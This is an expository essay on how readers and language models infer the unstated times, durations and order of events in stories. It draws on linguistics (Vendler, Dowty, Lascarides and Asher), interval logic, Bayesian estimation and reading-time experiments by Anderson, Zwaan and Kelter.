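# How readers and language models infer the unstated timing of events in stories

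## What stories leave unsaid about time

Stories give few dates and clock times, yet readers finish them with a fair idea of when things happened and how long they took. Readers combine the few times a writer gives with what they know about the world, such as how long a meal lasts, what people usually do in the evening, and which events must come before others. Psychologists and linguists study how people do this, and computer scientists study whether programs can do it too.

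Here is a short invented story.

> Nadia drove from Leeds to Aberdeen to see her brother. She pulled up outside his flat at six in the evening. Tom was still unpacking, and there was sand all over the hall. They cooked some pasta and talked about their mother.

The story contains only one clock time, but most readers who know roughly where the two cities are will think that Nadia set off in the late morning, because the drive takes six or seven hours. They will place the pasta at about seven and assume it was ready within the hour. They will also infer that Tom had been somewhere with a beach for longer than an afternoon, because he had a bag to unpack, and that he had probably got home that day or the day before. Any of these inferences could be wrong. For example, Nadia might have spent a night in Edinburgh on the way. But a reader with no view on any of these points would hardly have followed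 the story.

An *event*, in what follows, is anything a story presents as happening or lasting, so an illness or a marriage counts as much as a car journey. An event has a *start time* and an *end time*, and its *duration* is the time between them:

end time = start time + duration

Anyone who knows two of these can get the third, which is how a reader gets from six o'clock back to the late morning.

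### Missing times and missing events

The pasta, the drive and Tom's trip leave the reader with rather different jobs.

The writer mentions the cooking but gives no time for it, so the reader must infer the time from where it falls in the story and from general knowledge. Nadia could not have cooked in Tom's flat before she arrived, so the cooking began after six. People who cook pasta together after a long drive mostly do it that same evening.

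The writer states that Nadia arrived at six, so only the start of her drive is missing. The drive is by far the easiest of the three to time, provided the reader knows how long such a drive takes.

The writer never mentions Tom's trip, so the reader has to infer that it happened before working out when. The only evidence is that he was unpacking in a sandy hall. In *Temporal Reasoning on Implicit Events from Distant Supervision*, Zhou, Richardson and colleagues (2020) call an event *implicit* if the text does not mention it but a reader can infer it. In one of their examples, a boy needs braces, wears them for a while and is glad once they are off. The story doesn't mention him avoiding any foods, but a reader can infer that he did, and that he began before the braces came off. An event that the text mentions is *explicit*, so Nadia's drive is explicit even though the story doesn't say when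 it began.

The list of events a story implies has no natural end. Tom certainly travelled, Nadia very probably stayed the night, and she may have bought petrol near Perth. Readers can also infer lasting states. *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (Yu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studies how long people remain in the places they post from on social media. It notes that gardening in the backyard implies living there, while checking into an Airbnb suggests a stay of a few days. It also separates how long an event lasts from how long a person takes part in it. Someone who posts that the downtown music festival is packed this weekend may not be at the festival.

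The literary theorist Käte Hamburger would have objected to much of this. She held that if no term or image indicates time, then time is not in the narration (quoted in the University of Hamburg's *Time*, an entry in a handbook of narrative theory). On that view, there is no hour at which Nadia left Leeds. This may well be right about fiction, since there is nothing outside the story to check. But the inference only requires distinguishing times that fit the story from times that do not, and "she left Leeds at five that evening" does not fit. Researchers who write test questions about time take a similar approach. In *"Going on a vacation" takes longer than "Going for a walk"*, Zhou, Khashabi and colleagues (2019) had people mark answers as likely or unlikely, on the ground that there is no absolute truth.

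### Story time and the order of telling

Tom's trip ended before Nadia rang the bell, but the reader learns of it afterwards. *Story time* is time as it passes for the characters. It can differ from the telling in the order of events, and it nearly always differs in length. Nadia's drive lasts most of a day but takes up one sentence, while a conversation written out in full lasts about as long as it takes to read.

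Virgil's *Aeneid* is the standard example of a story told out of order. It opens with a storm at sea and a landing at Carthage, and Aeneas does not recount the fall of Troy, which happened seven years earlier, until the second book. Ordinary prose also contains small reversals. *An Overview Of Temporal Commonsense Reasoning and Acquisition* (Wenzel, 2023) gives the example "Mary went to the hospital. She broke her leg." Most readers infer that Mary broke her leg first, although the sentences are in the opposite order and no word such as "because" links them.

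*Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how often stories tell events out of order. The researchers wrote 360 short English narratives, most of them personal stories set in Bangladesh, and recorded how each pair of chosen events in a narrative related in time. When one event ended before the other began, the later event came first in the telling 23.9% of the time. Only 90 of the 360 narratives ran in strict chronological order.

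Dates give little help in the same collection. Only 22 of the narratives contain a year or a day of the month, and about a quarter of the 7,627 events appear in a sentence with any calendar expression, even counting weekdays, month names and clock times. These counts are rough because the researchers made them with a simple pattern-matching program. The researchers also wrote the narratives themselves for a study of relative time, so published fiction may well be different. Still, the narratives read like ordinary anecdotes, and the timing of their events comes mostly from tense and words like "before", "while" and "by then".

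### How two events can sit in time

When a story gives no dates, readers place its events relative to one another. The usual vocabulary for this comes from the computer scientist James Allen's *Maintaining Knowledge about Temporal Intervals* (1983). The paper treats each event as filling an interval, a stretch of time with a beginning and an end, and shows that two intervals can be related in exactly thirteen ways, called *interval relations*.

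| Relation | What it means | In the story |
|---|---|---|
| X before Y | X ends, and some time passes before Y begins | Tom's trip is before the pasta |
| X meets Y | Y begins at the moment X ends | Nadia's drive meets her visit |
| X overlaps Y | X begins first, Y begins before X is over, and X ends first | The drive overlaps the unpacking, if Tom opened his bag that afternoon |
| X during Y | X begins after Y begins and ends before Y ends | Nadia's parking is during the unpacking |
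| X finishes Y | X begins later than Y, and they end together | The last mile finishes the drive |

Each of the five relations has an inverse (if X is before Y, then Y is after X). The total is thirteen with the addition of "starts" (X and Y begin together, but X ends first), its inverse, and "equal".

Allen wanted such a scheme because much of what people know about time is relative and can't be expressed as a date, even a vague one. Suppose Nadia and Tom each had a shower that night, and the flat has one bathroom. The showers did not overlap, but nobody knows who went first. Recording this with dates means either guessing an order or giving two ranges that allow the showers to overlap. In Allen's scheme, one lists the relations that are still possible, which here are before, after, meets and met by.

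Readers can also combine two relations to infer a third. If the parking was during the unpacking, and the unpacking was before supper, then the reader can tell without clock times that the parking was before supper. Other combinations allow several answers. For example, if X overlaps Y and Y overlaps Z, then X may be before Z, meet it or overlap it. Sakhawat and colleagues count 169 ways to combine two relations, of which 97 yield a single answer.

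The relations don't specify how long events last. "The drive meets the visit" is true whether the drive takes twenty minutes or two days. A reader can learn from the relations that Nadia left before Tom finished unpacking, but has to know something about how long drives take to infer "late morning."

### Temporal commonsense

Researchers call that further knowledge *temporal commonsense*. Zhou, Khashabi and colleagues divide it into five parts, and the story about Nadia draws on most of them:

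- how long events last (a drive to Aberdeen takes hours, pasta takes minutes);
- the order they usually come in (people travel, then unpack);
- when they typically happen (supper belongs to the evening);
- how often they happen (people eat daily and go on holiday a few times a year at most);
- whether a state persists (the flat will still be Tom's next week).

Wenzel distinguishes temporal commonsense, such as knowing that a presidential term lasts years and not minutes, from knowledge of dated facts, such as who was president of the United States in 2009.

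Small changes in wording can reverse a reader's judgment about timing. In *Temporal Common Sense Acquisition with Minimal Supervision*, Zhou, Ning and colleagues (2020) ask whether Dr. Porter will be able to see a patient soon. Most people answer no if the doctor is taking a vacation and yes if the doctor is taking a walk outside. The verb is the same in both cases, so a list of verbs and their typical durations would not help a reader much.

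### Why writers leave the times out

People rarely state the obvious, and the philosopher Paul Grice made this a rule of cooperative talk. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), he asked speakers to be as informative as the purpose of the exchange requires, but no more. If a friend mending a car needs four screws, a helpful person hands over four, not two or six. Grice had doubts about the second half of the rule, since too much information might merely waste time. But he also saw that an unneeded detail may mislead, because the hearer will assume it was given for a reason. If a story said that Nadia took four seconds to shut the car door, most readers would wonder what was wrong with the door.

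In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme counted phrases in roughly a trillion words from the web and found "was late" 368,922 times and "was on time" 23,997 times. Few people can be late fifteen times as often as they are on time, but lateness is more worth mentioning. Gordon and Van Durme named this mismatch between the world and what people write about it *reporting bias*.

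Readers can also draw inferences from what a cooperative writer leaves out. In *Inverting Grice's Maxims to Learn Rules from Natural Language Extractions*, Sorower, Dietterich and colleagues draw a corollary that Grice did not state, that writers should not mislead by omission. Their example is a news report about "an Egyptian-born Canadian". The reporter included the second nationality because readers would otherwise have assumed that the man was Egyptian. Similarly, if snow had stretched Nadia's drive to fourteen hours, the writer should have said so, and since the story doesn't mention a delay, the reader may assume the drive was ordinary. This works less well with a detective novelist, who may be hiding the length of a drive on purpose.

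According to the University of Tübingen's *Time*, a short guide for students of narrative, a writer need not mark the passing of time, because readers expect time to pass, but does have to mark that two things happened at once. In the story about Nadia, the word "still" marks this overlap. Without it, readers could think Tom began unpacking after she arrived.

### Programs that learn from what people write

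A *language model*, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict words, which enables it to answer questions and write. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions with agreed answers that researchers use to compare programs. *Fine-tuning* is further training of a language model on examples of one task.

Yu and colleagues collected 4,312 social media posts, each labeled with how long its author would stay in the city it was posted from. They fine-tuned some older models on four fifths of the posts and tested them on the rest. Newer general-purpose models took the same test with only written instructions and no fine-tuning. A good score after fine-tuning shows that a model can learn the task from examples, whereas a good score without it suggests that the model already had the necessary knowledge.

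It is not clear whether a language model could learn from text how long events usually take, because writers leave out the obvious. Zhou, Ning and colleagues observe that hardly anyone writes "I opened the door in 3 seconds", while somebody might well write that it took an hour. A program that took such sentences at face value would overestimate how long it usually takes to open a door. Nair, Sankar and Pal (2025), in *TComQA*, likewise attribute language models' trouble with temporal commonsense to how rarely people state it.

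Text still contains indirect evidence about how long events take and how often they happen. "I opened my door during the fire alarm" implies that opening the door took no longer than the alarm lasted, and the complaint "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people normally sleep at least daily. A program that reads enough sentences like these might learn typical durations and frequencies that writers rarely state.

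The remaining questions are how people work out the times a writer leaves unstated, how much they agree with one another, and whether a language model can learn to do the same.

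## How a start or end time can be worked out

Suppose a writer says that Callum drove from Inverness to Leeds and arrived at six in the evening, but not when he left. To work out when he left, a reader has to judge whether he finished the drive, where it falls among the other events of the story, and how long such a drive takes. Grammar mostly settles whether he finished, and the order of telling provisionally places the drive among the other events. The reader has to estimate how long it took from what they already know about driving.

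### Whether the event reached its end

"Callum drove to Leeds" means that he got there, but "Callum was driving to Leeds" does not, since he may have turned back. This difference disappears when there is no destination, because "Callum was driving around" does mean that he drove around. Linguists call driving to Leeds *telic* because it has a natural endpoint, and driving around *atelic* because it can stop at any point.

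The standard classification comes from the philosopher Zeno Vendler, who sorted verbs into four classes.

| Class | Examples | Natural endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| State | know, believe | No |
| Activity | run, swim | No |
| Accomplishment | cross the street, draw a circle | Yes, after a process that leads up to it |
| Achievement | recognise, reach | Yes, with no stages that people normally pick out |

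The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tense and Aspect* (2014) gives a simple test for telic events, which are events with a natural endpoint. They can be described with a phrase like "in an hour". "Sam wrote a letter in an hour" sounds fine, but "Sam swam in an hour" sounds wrong, and we would say "Sam swam for an hour" instead.

A verb on its own is too small a unit for this. The linguist Dowty (1986), in *The Effects of Aspectual Class on the Temporal Structure of Discourse*, found three of the classes in the one sentence "John was walking to the station". Walking is an activity, walking to the station is an accomplishment, and the sentence as a whole describes a state, because of the "was". Dowty defined the classes by the stretches of time over which a sentence is true:

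- A sentence describes a state if, whenever it is true of a stretch of time, it is also true of every shorter stretch inside it. If John was asleep from one until two, he was asleep at half past one.
- For an activity the same holds down to some minimum size. Someone who walked from one until two also walked during most shorter parts of that hour, though a split second is too short to contain any walking.
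- For an accomplishment or an achievement, the sentence is false of every shorter stretch. If John took exactly from September to June to build a house, he did not build a house between October and May.

A completed drive to Leeds takes up exactly one stretch of time, so there is a single start time to look for. "John was asleep at two" gives only a moment during his sleep, and a speaker can naturally add that he fell asleep at noon.

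"Was driving" also places a moment inside a longer event. On Dowty's simplest definition, a sentence with "was driving" is true of a stretch of time if that stretch lies within a longer one that contains the whole event. "Callum was driving to Leeds at noon" therefore puts noon in the middle of a drive to Leeds. Taken literally, this means that Callum completed the drive and arrived, but the sentence leaves open whether he did. Linguists call this problem the *imperfective paradox*.

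Dowty answered that the complete drive need only exist in *inertia worlds*, which match the real world up to noon and afterwards stay as similar to it as possible. If this means that things go on as they normally would, some cases are hard to explain. John can be crossing the street when a truck is centimetres from hitting him, even though he would not normally reach the other side in that situation. And "Rebecca was running across the minefield" does not imply that people who do this usually reach the other side.

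The encyclopedia entry favours a solution from artificial intelligence, the *event calculus*. It represents running a mile as a process that begins, adds distance at some rate, and ends when the distance reaches a mile. It also assumes that nothing happens beyond what the text mentions. Under this assumption, "John was running a mile" implies that he finished, but the conclusion no longer follows if the writer adds that a truck hit him. Logicians call this kind of reasoning *non-monotonic* because a new premise can remove an old conclusion. It suits stories well, because a reader who expects Callum to arrive can drop that expectation when the engine fails.

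Sometimes a reader needs to know how long an event usually lasts to make sense of a sentence's grammar. The encyclopedia's example is "Pollini played Opus 111 for two weeks". Opus 111 is Beethoven's last piano sonata, which lasts about 25 minutes, so the sentence must describe many performances. A reader who did not know the sonata's length might picture one very long concert.

### What the order of telling suggests

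Dowty also proposed a rule for placing the events of successive sentences in time. If a sentence contains a date or clock time, the reader uses it. Otherwise, the reader places the sentence's time immediately after the previous sentence's time. In "John entered the president's office. The president walked over to him", the president walks over after John enters.

Dowty applied the rule to states too, although they seem to break it. If Mary enters the office and there is a copy of the budget on the desk, nobody supposes that the budget appeared just after she came in. The sentence about the budget does concern the moment after Mary's entrance, but a state that holds at one moment may have begun long before it, and readers know that documents tend to stay where people put them. A completed event, such as a walk across the room, cannot extend backwards in this way. Each new completed event therefore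 moves story time forward, while states and activities usually form the background.

Dowty deliberately left "immediately after" vague, so his rule gives the order of events but not the time between them. The president crosses the office within seconds or minutes. In another of his examples, John moves to Boston in July, finds work in a steel mill and becomes close friends with his boss. These events are days or weeks apart, perhaps longer. Dowty left readers to estimate the gaps from the story's level of detail and from common knowledge of how such events usually follow one another.

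Dowty also listed exceptions to the rule. A second sentence may describe the same event in more detail, as when John washes his face and the next sentence adds that he washed slowly. It may also describe something simultaneous, or one course of a dinner already mentioned. He concluded that the rule was a default, and wondered whether it was a rule at all or just the usual result of people applying general principles of conversation and their knowledge of events.

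There is a harder exception in "Max fell. John pushed him." Most people take it that the push came first. Yet in "Max stood up. John greeted him", which has the same grammar, the events happen in the order of telling. Lascarides and Asher (1993), in *Temporal interpretation, discourse relations and commonsense entailment*, explained such differences with default rules that causal knowledge can override. A shorter paper, Lascarides and Asher's *Discourse Relations and Defeasible Knowledge*, works through the example. It needs three rules:

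1. If two clauses belong together, the second normally continues the narrative, so its event comes later.
2. If two clauses belong together, and the first describes someone falling and the second describes someone pushing that person, the push normally caused the fall.
3. Effects never come before their causes.

When Max stands up, only rule 1 applies, so the greeting comes second. When Max falls, rules 1 and 2 both apply and, given rule 3, they conflict. The more specific rule then takes precedence. Rule 2 is more specific because it applies only where rule 1 does and also requires a fall and a push. Lascarides and Asher call this the Penguin Principle. Penguins are birds, and birds normally fly, but penguins normally don't, so a reader told that Tweety is a penguin concludes that Tweety doesn't fly. If neither of two conflicting rules is more specific, neither conclusion follows.

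The same method applies to states. By default, a state is assumed to overlap the events around it, so in "Max opened the door. The room was pitch dark", the room was already dark when Max opened the door. In "Max switched off the light. The room was pitch dark", a more specific rule about light switches overrides that default, so the darkness begins when Max switches off the light.

Context can reverse the order again. *Temporal Coherence and Defeasible Knowledge* (Lascarides and Oberlander, 1993) gives an example in which Max and John are at the edge of a cliff. Max feels a blow to the neck, he falls, John pushes him, and he rolls over the edge. Now the push follows the fall, though the two sentences describing them are the same as before. Small details matter too. A man who takes an aspirin was probably sick beforehand, but if he takes an overdose of aspirin, he is probably sick afterwards.

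These examples are a little artificial, and Lascarides and Oberlander admit that writers rarely reverse the order of events without marking it with a word such as "because" or "had". Sakhawat and colleagues' count of out-of-order events is consistent with this because it includes marked reversals. Yao and Huang (2018), in *Temporal Event Knowledge Acquisition via Identifying Narratives*, used the default to collect knowledge about the order of events. They found 287,000 narrative paragraphs in news, novels and blogs, assumed that each ran in time order, and extracted about 19,000 pairs of events that tend to come in a particular sequence. But their program selected paragraphs in which a character does one thing after another in the past tense, where the default ought to work best.

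### What logic leaves undecided

Default reasoning and grammar have not yet given us a departure time for Callum. *Semantic interpretation of temporal information by abductive inference*, by Verdoolaege, Denecker and colleagues, describes a logic program meant to work out actual times from Dutch sentences. *Abduction* is reasoning from an observation to assumptions that would explain it, as when someone sees a wet street and supposes that it rained. Here the observation is a sentence, and the program looks for a set of times that would make it true.

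Their main example means "I was sick yesterday". The program had rules for each part of it:

- The verb introduces a period of sickness.
- The tense requires a time before the moment of speaking, and the sickness must overlap that time.
- "Yesterday" confines that time to the day before the one on which the speaker is talking.

From these, the program produced an answer in which the speaker talks during the first hour of 2 January 1999 and the sickness lasts all of 1 January. These periods satisfy every rule, but the researchers say the program chose them "rather arbitrarily".

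The program correctly used information that the researchers added. Given that the sickness lasted from six until eight in the evening on 21 May 2000, it worked out that the speaker was talking on 22 May. When asked whether the speaker could have said the sentence before falling sick, it answered no. It therefore got right whatever follows from the tense and from "yesterday". But it had no information about how long people are usually sick, so it treated a sickness of two hours and one that lasted all day as equally possible.

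The program also processed one sentence at a time, so it did not use the order in which events were told. Its smallest unit of time was an hour. It could treat "in an hour" as an upper limit on the duration of a telic event, but it could not handle "for an hour".

Verdoolaege and colleagues chose logic partly because it would be easy to add knowledge of the world. Suppose someone added a rule that the drive from Inverness to Leeds takes between seven and ten hours. Given an arrival at 18:00, a program of this kind could then rule out a start at noon. It would return a start between 08:00 and 11:00, but the choice within that range would be arbitrary. A person would still have to supply the seven- and ten-hour limits.

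### Subtracting the duration

In *Temporal Reasoning in Natural Language Understanding*, the computer scientist Nakhimovsky suggested three ways to store knowledge about how long events last. The most general is to record what a duration depends on. Reading time, for example, depends on the length and genre of the text and on the reader's skill. For events of fairly stable length, a range is enough, such as one to two hours for a lecture. For most events, one can at least give a time scale, meaning the units people would naturally use to measure them.

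Nakhimovsky's description of telic events also helps explain why their durations are easier to estimate. A telic process uses up a fixed amount of something. Walking from one place to another uses up the distance between them, so a reader who knows the distance and the pace can work out the time. Driving around uses up no particular distance, so knowing the speed isn't enough to work out how long it lasts.

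Callum's drive is about 360 miles. Suppose a reader thinks it takes somewhere between seven and ten hours, depending on traffic and stops, and considers every value in that range equally likely. This spread of expected durations is a *duration prior*. To find the start, the reader subtracts the duration from the arrival time:

start = end − duration

A drive that lasted between seven and ten hours and ended at 18:00 began between 08:00 and 11:00. All start times in that range are equally likely, so each of the three hours has a one-third chance of containing the start. The mean duration is 8.5 hours, so the mean start time is 09:30.

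The reader then learns from a later line that Callum left after dropping his children at school at nine. This rules out the starts before 09:00, which had a third of the probability. The reader divides the remaining probabilities by two thirds so that they add up to one, which gives each of the two remaining hours a probability of one half.

| | Possible start | Mean start | Mean length of drive |
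|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival and duration prior | 08:00 to 11:00 | 09:30 | 8.5 hours |
| With the school run | 09:00 to 11:00 | 10:00 | 8 hours |

The line about the school has also changed the estimate of the drive. It can't have taken more than nine hours, and on average it now takes half an hour less than the reader thought. In general terms, if *s* is a possible start and *e* is the new evidence, this is Bayes' rule:

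P(*s* given *e*) = P(*s*) × P(*e* given *s*) ÷ P(*e*)

Here P(*e* given *s*) is 1 for starts after nine and 0 for earlier ones, and P(*e*) is two thirds.

Cutting the range off at nine is a bit crude because it makes 10:55 as likely as 09:05. A man who leaves at 10:55 has spent nearly two hours doing something the writer didn't mention. If Dowty is right about "immediately after", the reader should favour the earlier times. If a departure becomes half as likely with each hour after nine, the mean start moves from 10:00 to about 09:47. The "half" is a guess, but any reasonable figure would also make the estimate earlier.

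The flat range has a worse fault at its edges. If the writer had put Callum's departure at 11:30, the drive would have taken six and a half hours. This reader gave that duration zero probability, so the calculation would break down. A real reader would conclude that he drove fast. A better prior would have a peak in the middle and thin tails on both sides.

Readers can also work forwards, adding an event's likely duration to its start time to estimate when it ends. Nakhimovsky discusses a children's book in which a mother sends Hartley and Phoebe to mend a windmill on the prairie. While they are walking, the reader expects them to get there before dark. A page of background follows, and when the story returns to the children, they are standing at the windmill.

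People may not keep numbers like these in their heads. Khemlani, Harrison and Trafton (2015) propose in *Episodes, events, and models* that people represent an event by one marker for its start and another for its end, and they note that exact lengths are difficult to represent this way.

### Where the calculation gets harder

If the same journey took place in a novel set in 1750, the verbs and the order of telling could stay the same, but a rider covering thirty to forty miles a day would need nine to twelve days to get from Inverness to Leeds. Six o'clock would barely help a reader work out what hour he left, and the school run at nine would give an hour without narrowing down the date. A reader who assumed a modern duration would be wrong by more than a week. Nakhimovsky observed that the units people use for time depend partly on their civilisation and partly on human biology. The only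 sign of the period may be a date on the first page or a mention of candles.

When a journey is interrupted, the reader can work out when it began by counting back from the point where it stopped. If Callum was driving to Leeds when his engine failed outside Perth at one o'clock, and the drive to Perth takes about two to two and a half hours, the reader can put his departure between 10:30 and 11:00. This works because the distance he covered indicates how long he had been driving. It would be much harder to work out when someone started a letter that a telephone call interrupted, unless the reader is told how much had been written.

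A journey can also include a stop. Suppose Callum reached Leeds at six as before, but stopped for a two-hour lunch with a friend on top of the ordinary delays. His departure then moves back to between 06:00 and 09:00. This leaves almost no time for the school run, so a reader who accepts both the lunch and the school run has to assume that the drive was quicker than usual or the lunch shorter.

The story gives a rough beginning for John's friendship with his boss in Boston, some time after he took the job, but no end. Knowing how long friendships usually last doesn't help much, since they last anywhere from months to a lifetime. Readers instead assume that a state continues until something changes it. Dowty gives the example of a book on a table. If Mary removes it many sentences later, the story makes sense without any reminder that the book was there. He notes that the assumption is stronger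 for some states than for others, and it fails for a runner at the finish line, who won't stay there. If John and his boss go fishing together ten years later, the friendship has probably lasted at least ten years, though it may have had gaps. Nakhimovsky raised such gaps as an objection to Dowty's definition of states, since a man who gets up once in the night has still slept from ten to six.

The arithmetic is the same in a flashback, but the reader can easily apply it to the wrong day. The word "had" often marks the flashback. In one of Dowty's examples, John hurries to Mary's house after work, "But Mary had already left for dinner." From "had", the reader can tell that Mary left before John arrived, but not how long before. Other flashbacks have no such marker. Nakhimovsky describes a passage where a man named Harvey gradually confesses to an investigator, and the next sentence begins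 "He arrived at the bank at 4 p.m." The tense is the same, but he arrived at the bank on the day of the crime. If Callum's arrival at six came in a passage like this, about the previous Christmas, he would still have left between eight and eleven, but on a day in December.

It can be just as hard to tell when a flashback is over. If Harvey takes a sip of water in the next sentence, the story is back in the room with the investigator, but he may not have finished his confession.

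## What reading experiments show

A reader could work out when Callum left Inverness by subtracting the usual length of the drive, but may not do so while reading. Psychologists can't observe this inference directly, so they time how long people spend on each sentence and how long they take to recall something from earlier in the story. If an experimenter changes only how long an event would usually last, and the reading or recall times change, then readers were probably using what they know about durations.

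### When a time jump outlasts the scene

Suppose a couple in a story are watching a film, and the next sentence begins "Seven hours later". Anyone who knows how long films last will assume that the film has ended, even though the writer hasn't said so. If the story mentioned a projectionist, he is probably no longer part of it, though the couple still are.

In her University of Glasgow doctoral thesis, *Text comprehension*, Anderson (1982) tested whether readers treat characters in this way. The thesis describes the work at more length than her better-known 1983 paper with Simon Garrod and Anthony Sanford. To find out how long people expect familiar scenes to last, she first asked 20 undergraduates for the likely range of durations of 20 such scenes. The students broadly agreed on which scenes last longer than others. For each scene, she then chose one time jump within the range and another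 clearly beyond it.

| Scene | Range the students gave | Jump within the range | Jump beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the baby | 30 seconds to 1 hour | 5 minutes | 1 day |
| At the cinema | 30 minutes to 3 hours | 10 minutes | 7 hours |
| In the restaurant | 30 minutes to 3 hours | 40 minutes | 5 hours |
| The operation | 15 minutes to 7 hours | 7 hours | 7 days |
| The holiday | 3 days to 4 weeks | 3 days | 3 months |

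Seven hours is too long for a film but just about possible for an operation. If readers react to "seven hours later" in a story about a film but not in one about an operation, they can't be reacting to the number of hours alone.

Anderson wrote a four-line passage for each scene. Each passage introduced a main character, usually by name, and then a character who belonged to the scene, such as the projectionist in a cinema. After a line of description, the story jumped forward in time. In the cinema passage, "the film was forgotten" either ten minutes or seven hours later. Forty-three students read the passages and added a line to each. The character who belonged to the scene was mentioned in 17.5% of the added lines when the jump fell within the scene's usual duration, and in about 10% when it went beyond that. The main character was mentioned in about 36% of the lines after the shorter jumps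 and nearly half after the longer ones.

People adding a line to a story can take as long as they like, so they might have worked out that the film was over only when they had to write something. To address this, Anderson had 40 students read similar passages on a screen, pressing a bar to bring up each new line, while a computer recorded how long they spent on each one. In one passage, Mrs Grey is on a bus and the conductor collects the fares. Her joints still ache either ten minutes or ten hours later, depending on the version. After the last line, the students answered a question about each character.

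Readers took 1,795 milliseconds on average to read a line with a time jump beyond the event's usual range, and 1,697 for one within it. The two versions of a line often differed by a single word. The difference was only about a tenth of a second, but it barely correlated with the size of the jump in hours (0.07 across the passages). Anderson thought it unlikely that readers slowed down simply because the longer jumps were odd, as "seven centuries later" would be. Oddness should have slowed the next line too, but a next line about the main character took no longer than usual.

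After a jump beyond the range, the students were also slower to answer questions about characters like the conductor, but not about characters like Mrs Grey. The result held when Anderson tested it across readers and across passages, but not on a stricter test that combined the two. The students also took slightly longer to read a final line that referred to the conductor as "he", but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

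Anderson suspected that the minor character's predictability mattered. Of 48 people asked who would appear at a trial, 45 had mentioned a judge and two had mentioned a clerk of court. A further experiment, with 40 students and 32 passages, compared expected and unexpected characters, such as spectators and ballboys at a tennis match. A jump beyond the range made readers slower on references to unexpected characters but had no reliable effect on references to expected ones. Perhaps readers can use their general knowledge of tennis matches to recall the expected characters even after the match has ended.

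In this last experiment, though, the lines with longer jumps were no slower to read overall. Anderson had students' estimates for only 11 of the 32 scenes and chose the jumps for the rest herself. Those 11 passages still showed the slowdown. In an earlier experiment with 14 short passages, she also judged by intuition which jumps were large, and found no slowdown. A jump seems to slow readers when it is too long by their own standards, though Anderson made this comparison only after seeing the results.

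The passages were also short and rather stiff, and each had a title that named the scene. Readers of a novel, by contrast, would have to recognise that a scene was set in a cinema. Once readers know the setting, they draw on general knowledge, which Zwaan and Radvansky (1998) distinguish from a *situation model*, the reader's mental picture of one particular event. Knowing what usually happens in restaurants is general knowledge, while a picture of one visit to Chez Pierre on a certain Thursday is a situation model. Anderson's students used general knowledge of how long films usually last to decide whether the film in their situation model was still running.

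### Jumps of any length

In a 1996 study that he summarises on his blog (Zwaan, 2013), the psychologist Rolf Zwaan compared the effects of "an hour later" and "a moment later", which hardly interrupts a story. People read the sentences with an hour's jump more slowly. They also had more trouble retrieving what came before the jump, and linked the events on either side of it less closely in long-term memory. Since an hour fits inside most films, parties and operations, these results suggest that readers respond to more than whether a scene has ended.

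Readers need much less knowledge to produce such a result than to produce Anderson's, because they could react to the words "an hour later" without knowing how long a party lasts. The jump in time alone can't explain Anderson's effect, because both versions of her sentence contained one and the story still made a difference.

Other evidence supports the general effect of jumps in time. Anderson began her thesis by asking people where new paragraphs should start in continuous prose, and they tended to choose sentences with phrases like "Eighteen years later". The four experiments in *Temporal changes as event boundaries* suggest that readers treat a change of time as the end of one event and the start of another, and then recall earlier information more slowly and less accurately. In *Time travel through language*, Ditman, Holcomb and Kuperberg (2008) recorded readers' electrical brain responses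 to jumps of a second, an hour or a year, and concluded that jumps quickly make earlier information harder to retrieve.

Zwaan and his colleagues explain such findings with the *event-indexing model*. In this model, readers track who is involved in each event, when and where it happens, what causes it, and what the characters are trying to do. They give each new event a label, or index, for each of these five things. The more labels two events share, the more strongly readers connect them in memory, and a change in any label takes effort to process. Two events share a time label if they happen together or if one directly follows the other.

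One way to test the model is to have people read a story and then group the verbs that seem to belong together. Tang, Song and Matsumi (2025), in *The impact of vividness of visual imagery*, did this with 29 Chinese speakers who were advanced learners of Japanese. The participants read the opening of a Haruki Murakami story about a waitress working on her twentieth birthday. They tended to group verbs for events that shared a time, place or character, but shared causes and goals had no significant effect. The study used few readers and a short passage, but time apparently mattered even to people reading a foreign language.

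The model doesn't include an explanation of how readers know that two events are close together in time. If the story has a phrase like "an hour later", they only need to read it. If the story moves directly from one event to the next, the second event keeps the first one's time label in the model, regardless of how long either event lasted.

### When the writer mentions no time at all

Kelter, Kaup and Claus (2004), in *Representing a Described Sequence of Events*, tested whether the length of an event matters when the story has no jump in time and no clock time. In one story, the main character decorates a Christmas tree, then goes to another place and either puts cookies on plates or bakes them. A new activity follows, and a sentence in it refers back to something from the first scene. The reader has to know that baking takes much longer, because the story doesn't say so.

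Forty-four students in Berlin read 20 such stories in German at their own pace, mixed with 38 others that helped hide the pattern. Each student saw half of the stories with the short activity and half with the long one. The researchers timed the sentence that referred back to the first scene. A second experiment tested memory by showing a word and asking whether it had appeared in the story, and a third timed sentences again. Across the three experiments, readers found it harder to return to the first scene when the activity in between would have taken longer.

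The event-indexing model doesn't predict this. In both versions the decorating, the cookies and the new activity follow one another directly, so their time labels should link them equally well. Kelter and colleagues suggest that readers instead imagine the events unfolding, somewhat as they would live through them. A longer event then puts the tree further in the past, and readers take longer to get back to it.

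The researchers also moved the tree further back in time by having the story skip ahead, instead of describing a longer activity. This made no difference to how easily readers could access it in memory. The researchers proposed that readers imagine the scene until it breaks off, then start again after the jump. Readers don't imagine the skipped time, so its length has no effect. If this is right, four hours of baking affect the reader more than four skipped hours.

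The two versions of each story differed in more than duration. Baking involves more steps than filling plates, and it may bring more to mind. Coll-Florit and Gennari (2011), in *Time in Language*, found that people took longer to process verbs and phrases for lasting states and events, such as owing 50 euros, than for brief ones, such as losing 50 euros. The longer people judged an event to last, the more time they tended to need. But the lasting events also appeared in a wider variety of situations, and people associated a wider variety of things with them. Processing time tended to increase with this variety too, so readers may have been slower because a longer event brings more to mind, whether or not they imagined it going on for a long time.

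This doubt applies less to Kelter and colleagues, because they measured reading time on a later sentence about an earlier scene. By then readers should have resolved any difficulty with the baking, unless the effort carried over. So the results are fair evidence that readers register how long an event lasts even when the text doesn't say, at least when they are distinguishing minutes from something much longer.

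Khemlani and colleagues' mental-model account allows for this kind of imagining. It holds that people can represent events like a film that takes time to run, or arrange them in order along an imagined line and read off which came first. People told that John showered before his coffee and had his coffee before breakfast quickly conclude that he showered before breakfast. But if they know only that he showered before both, the coffee and breakfast could have come in either order, and people tend to picture just one.

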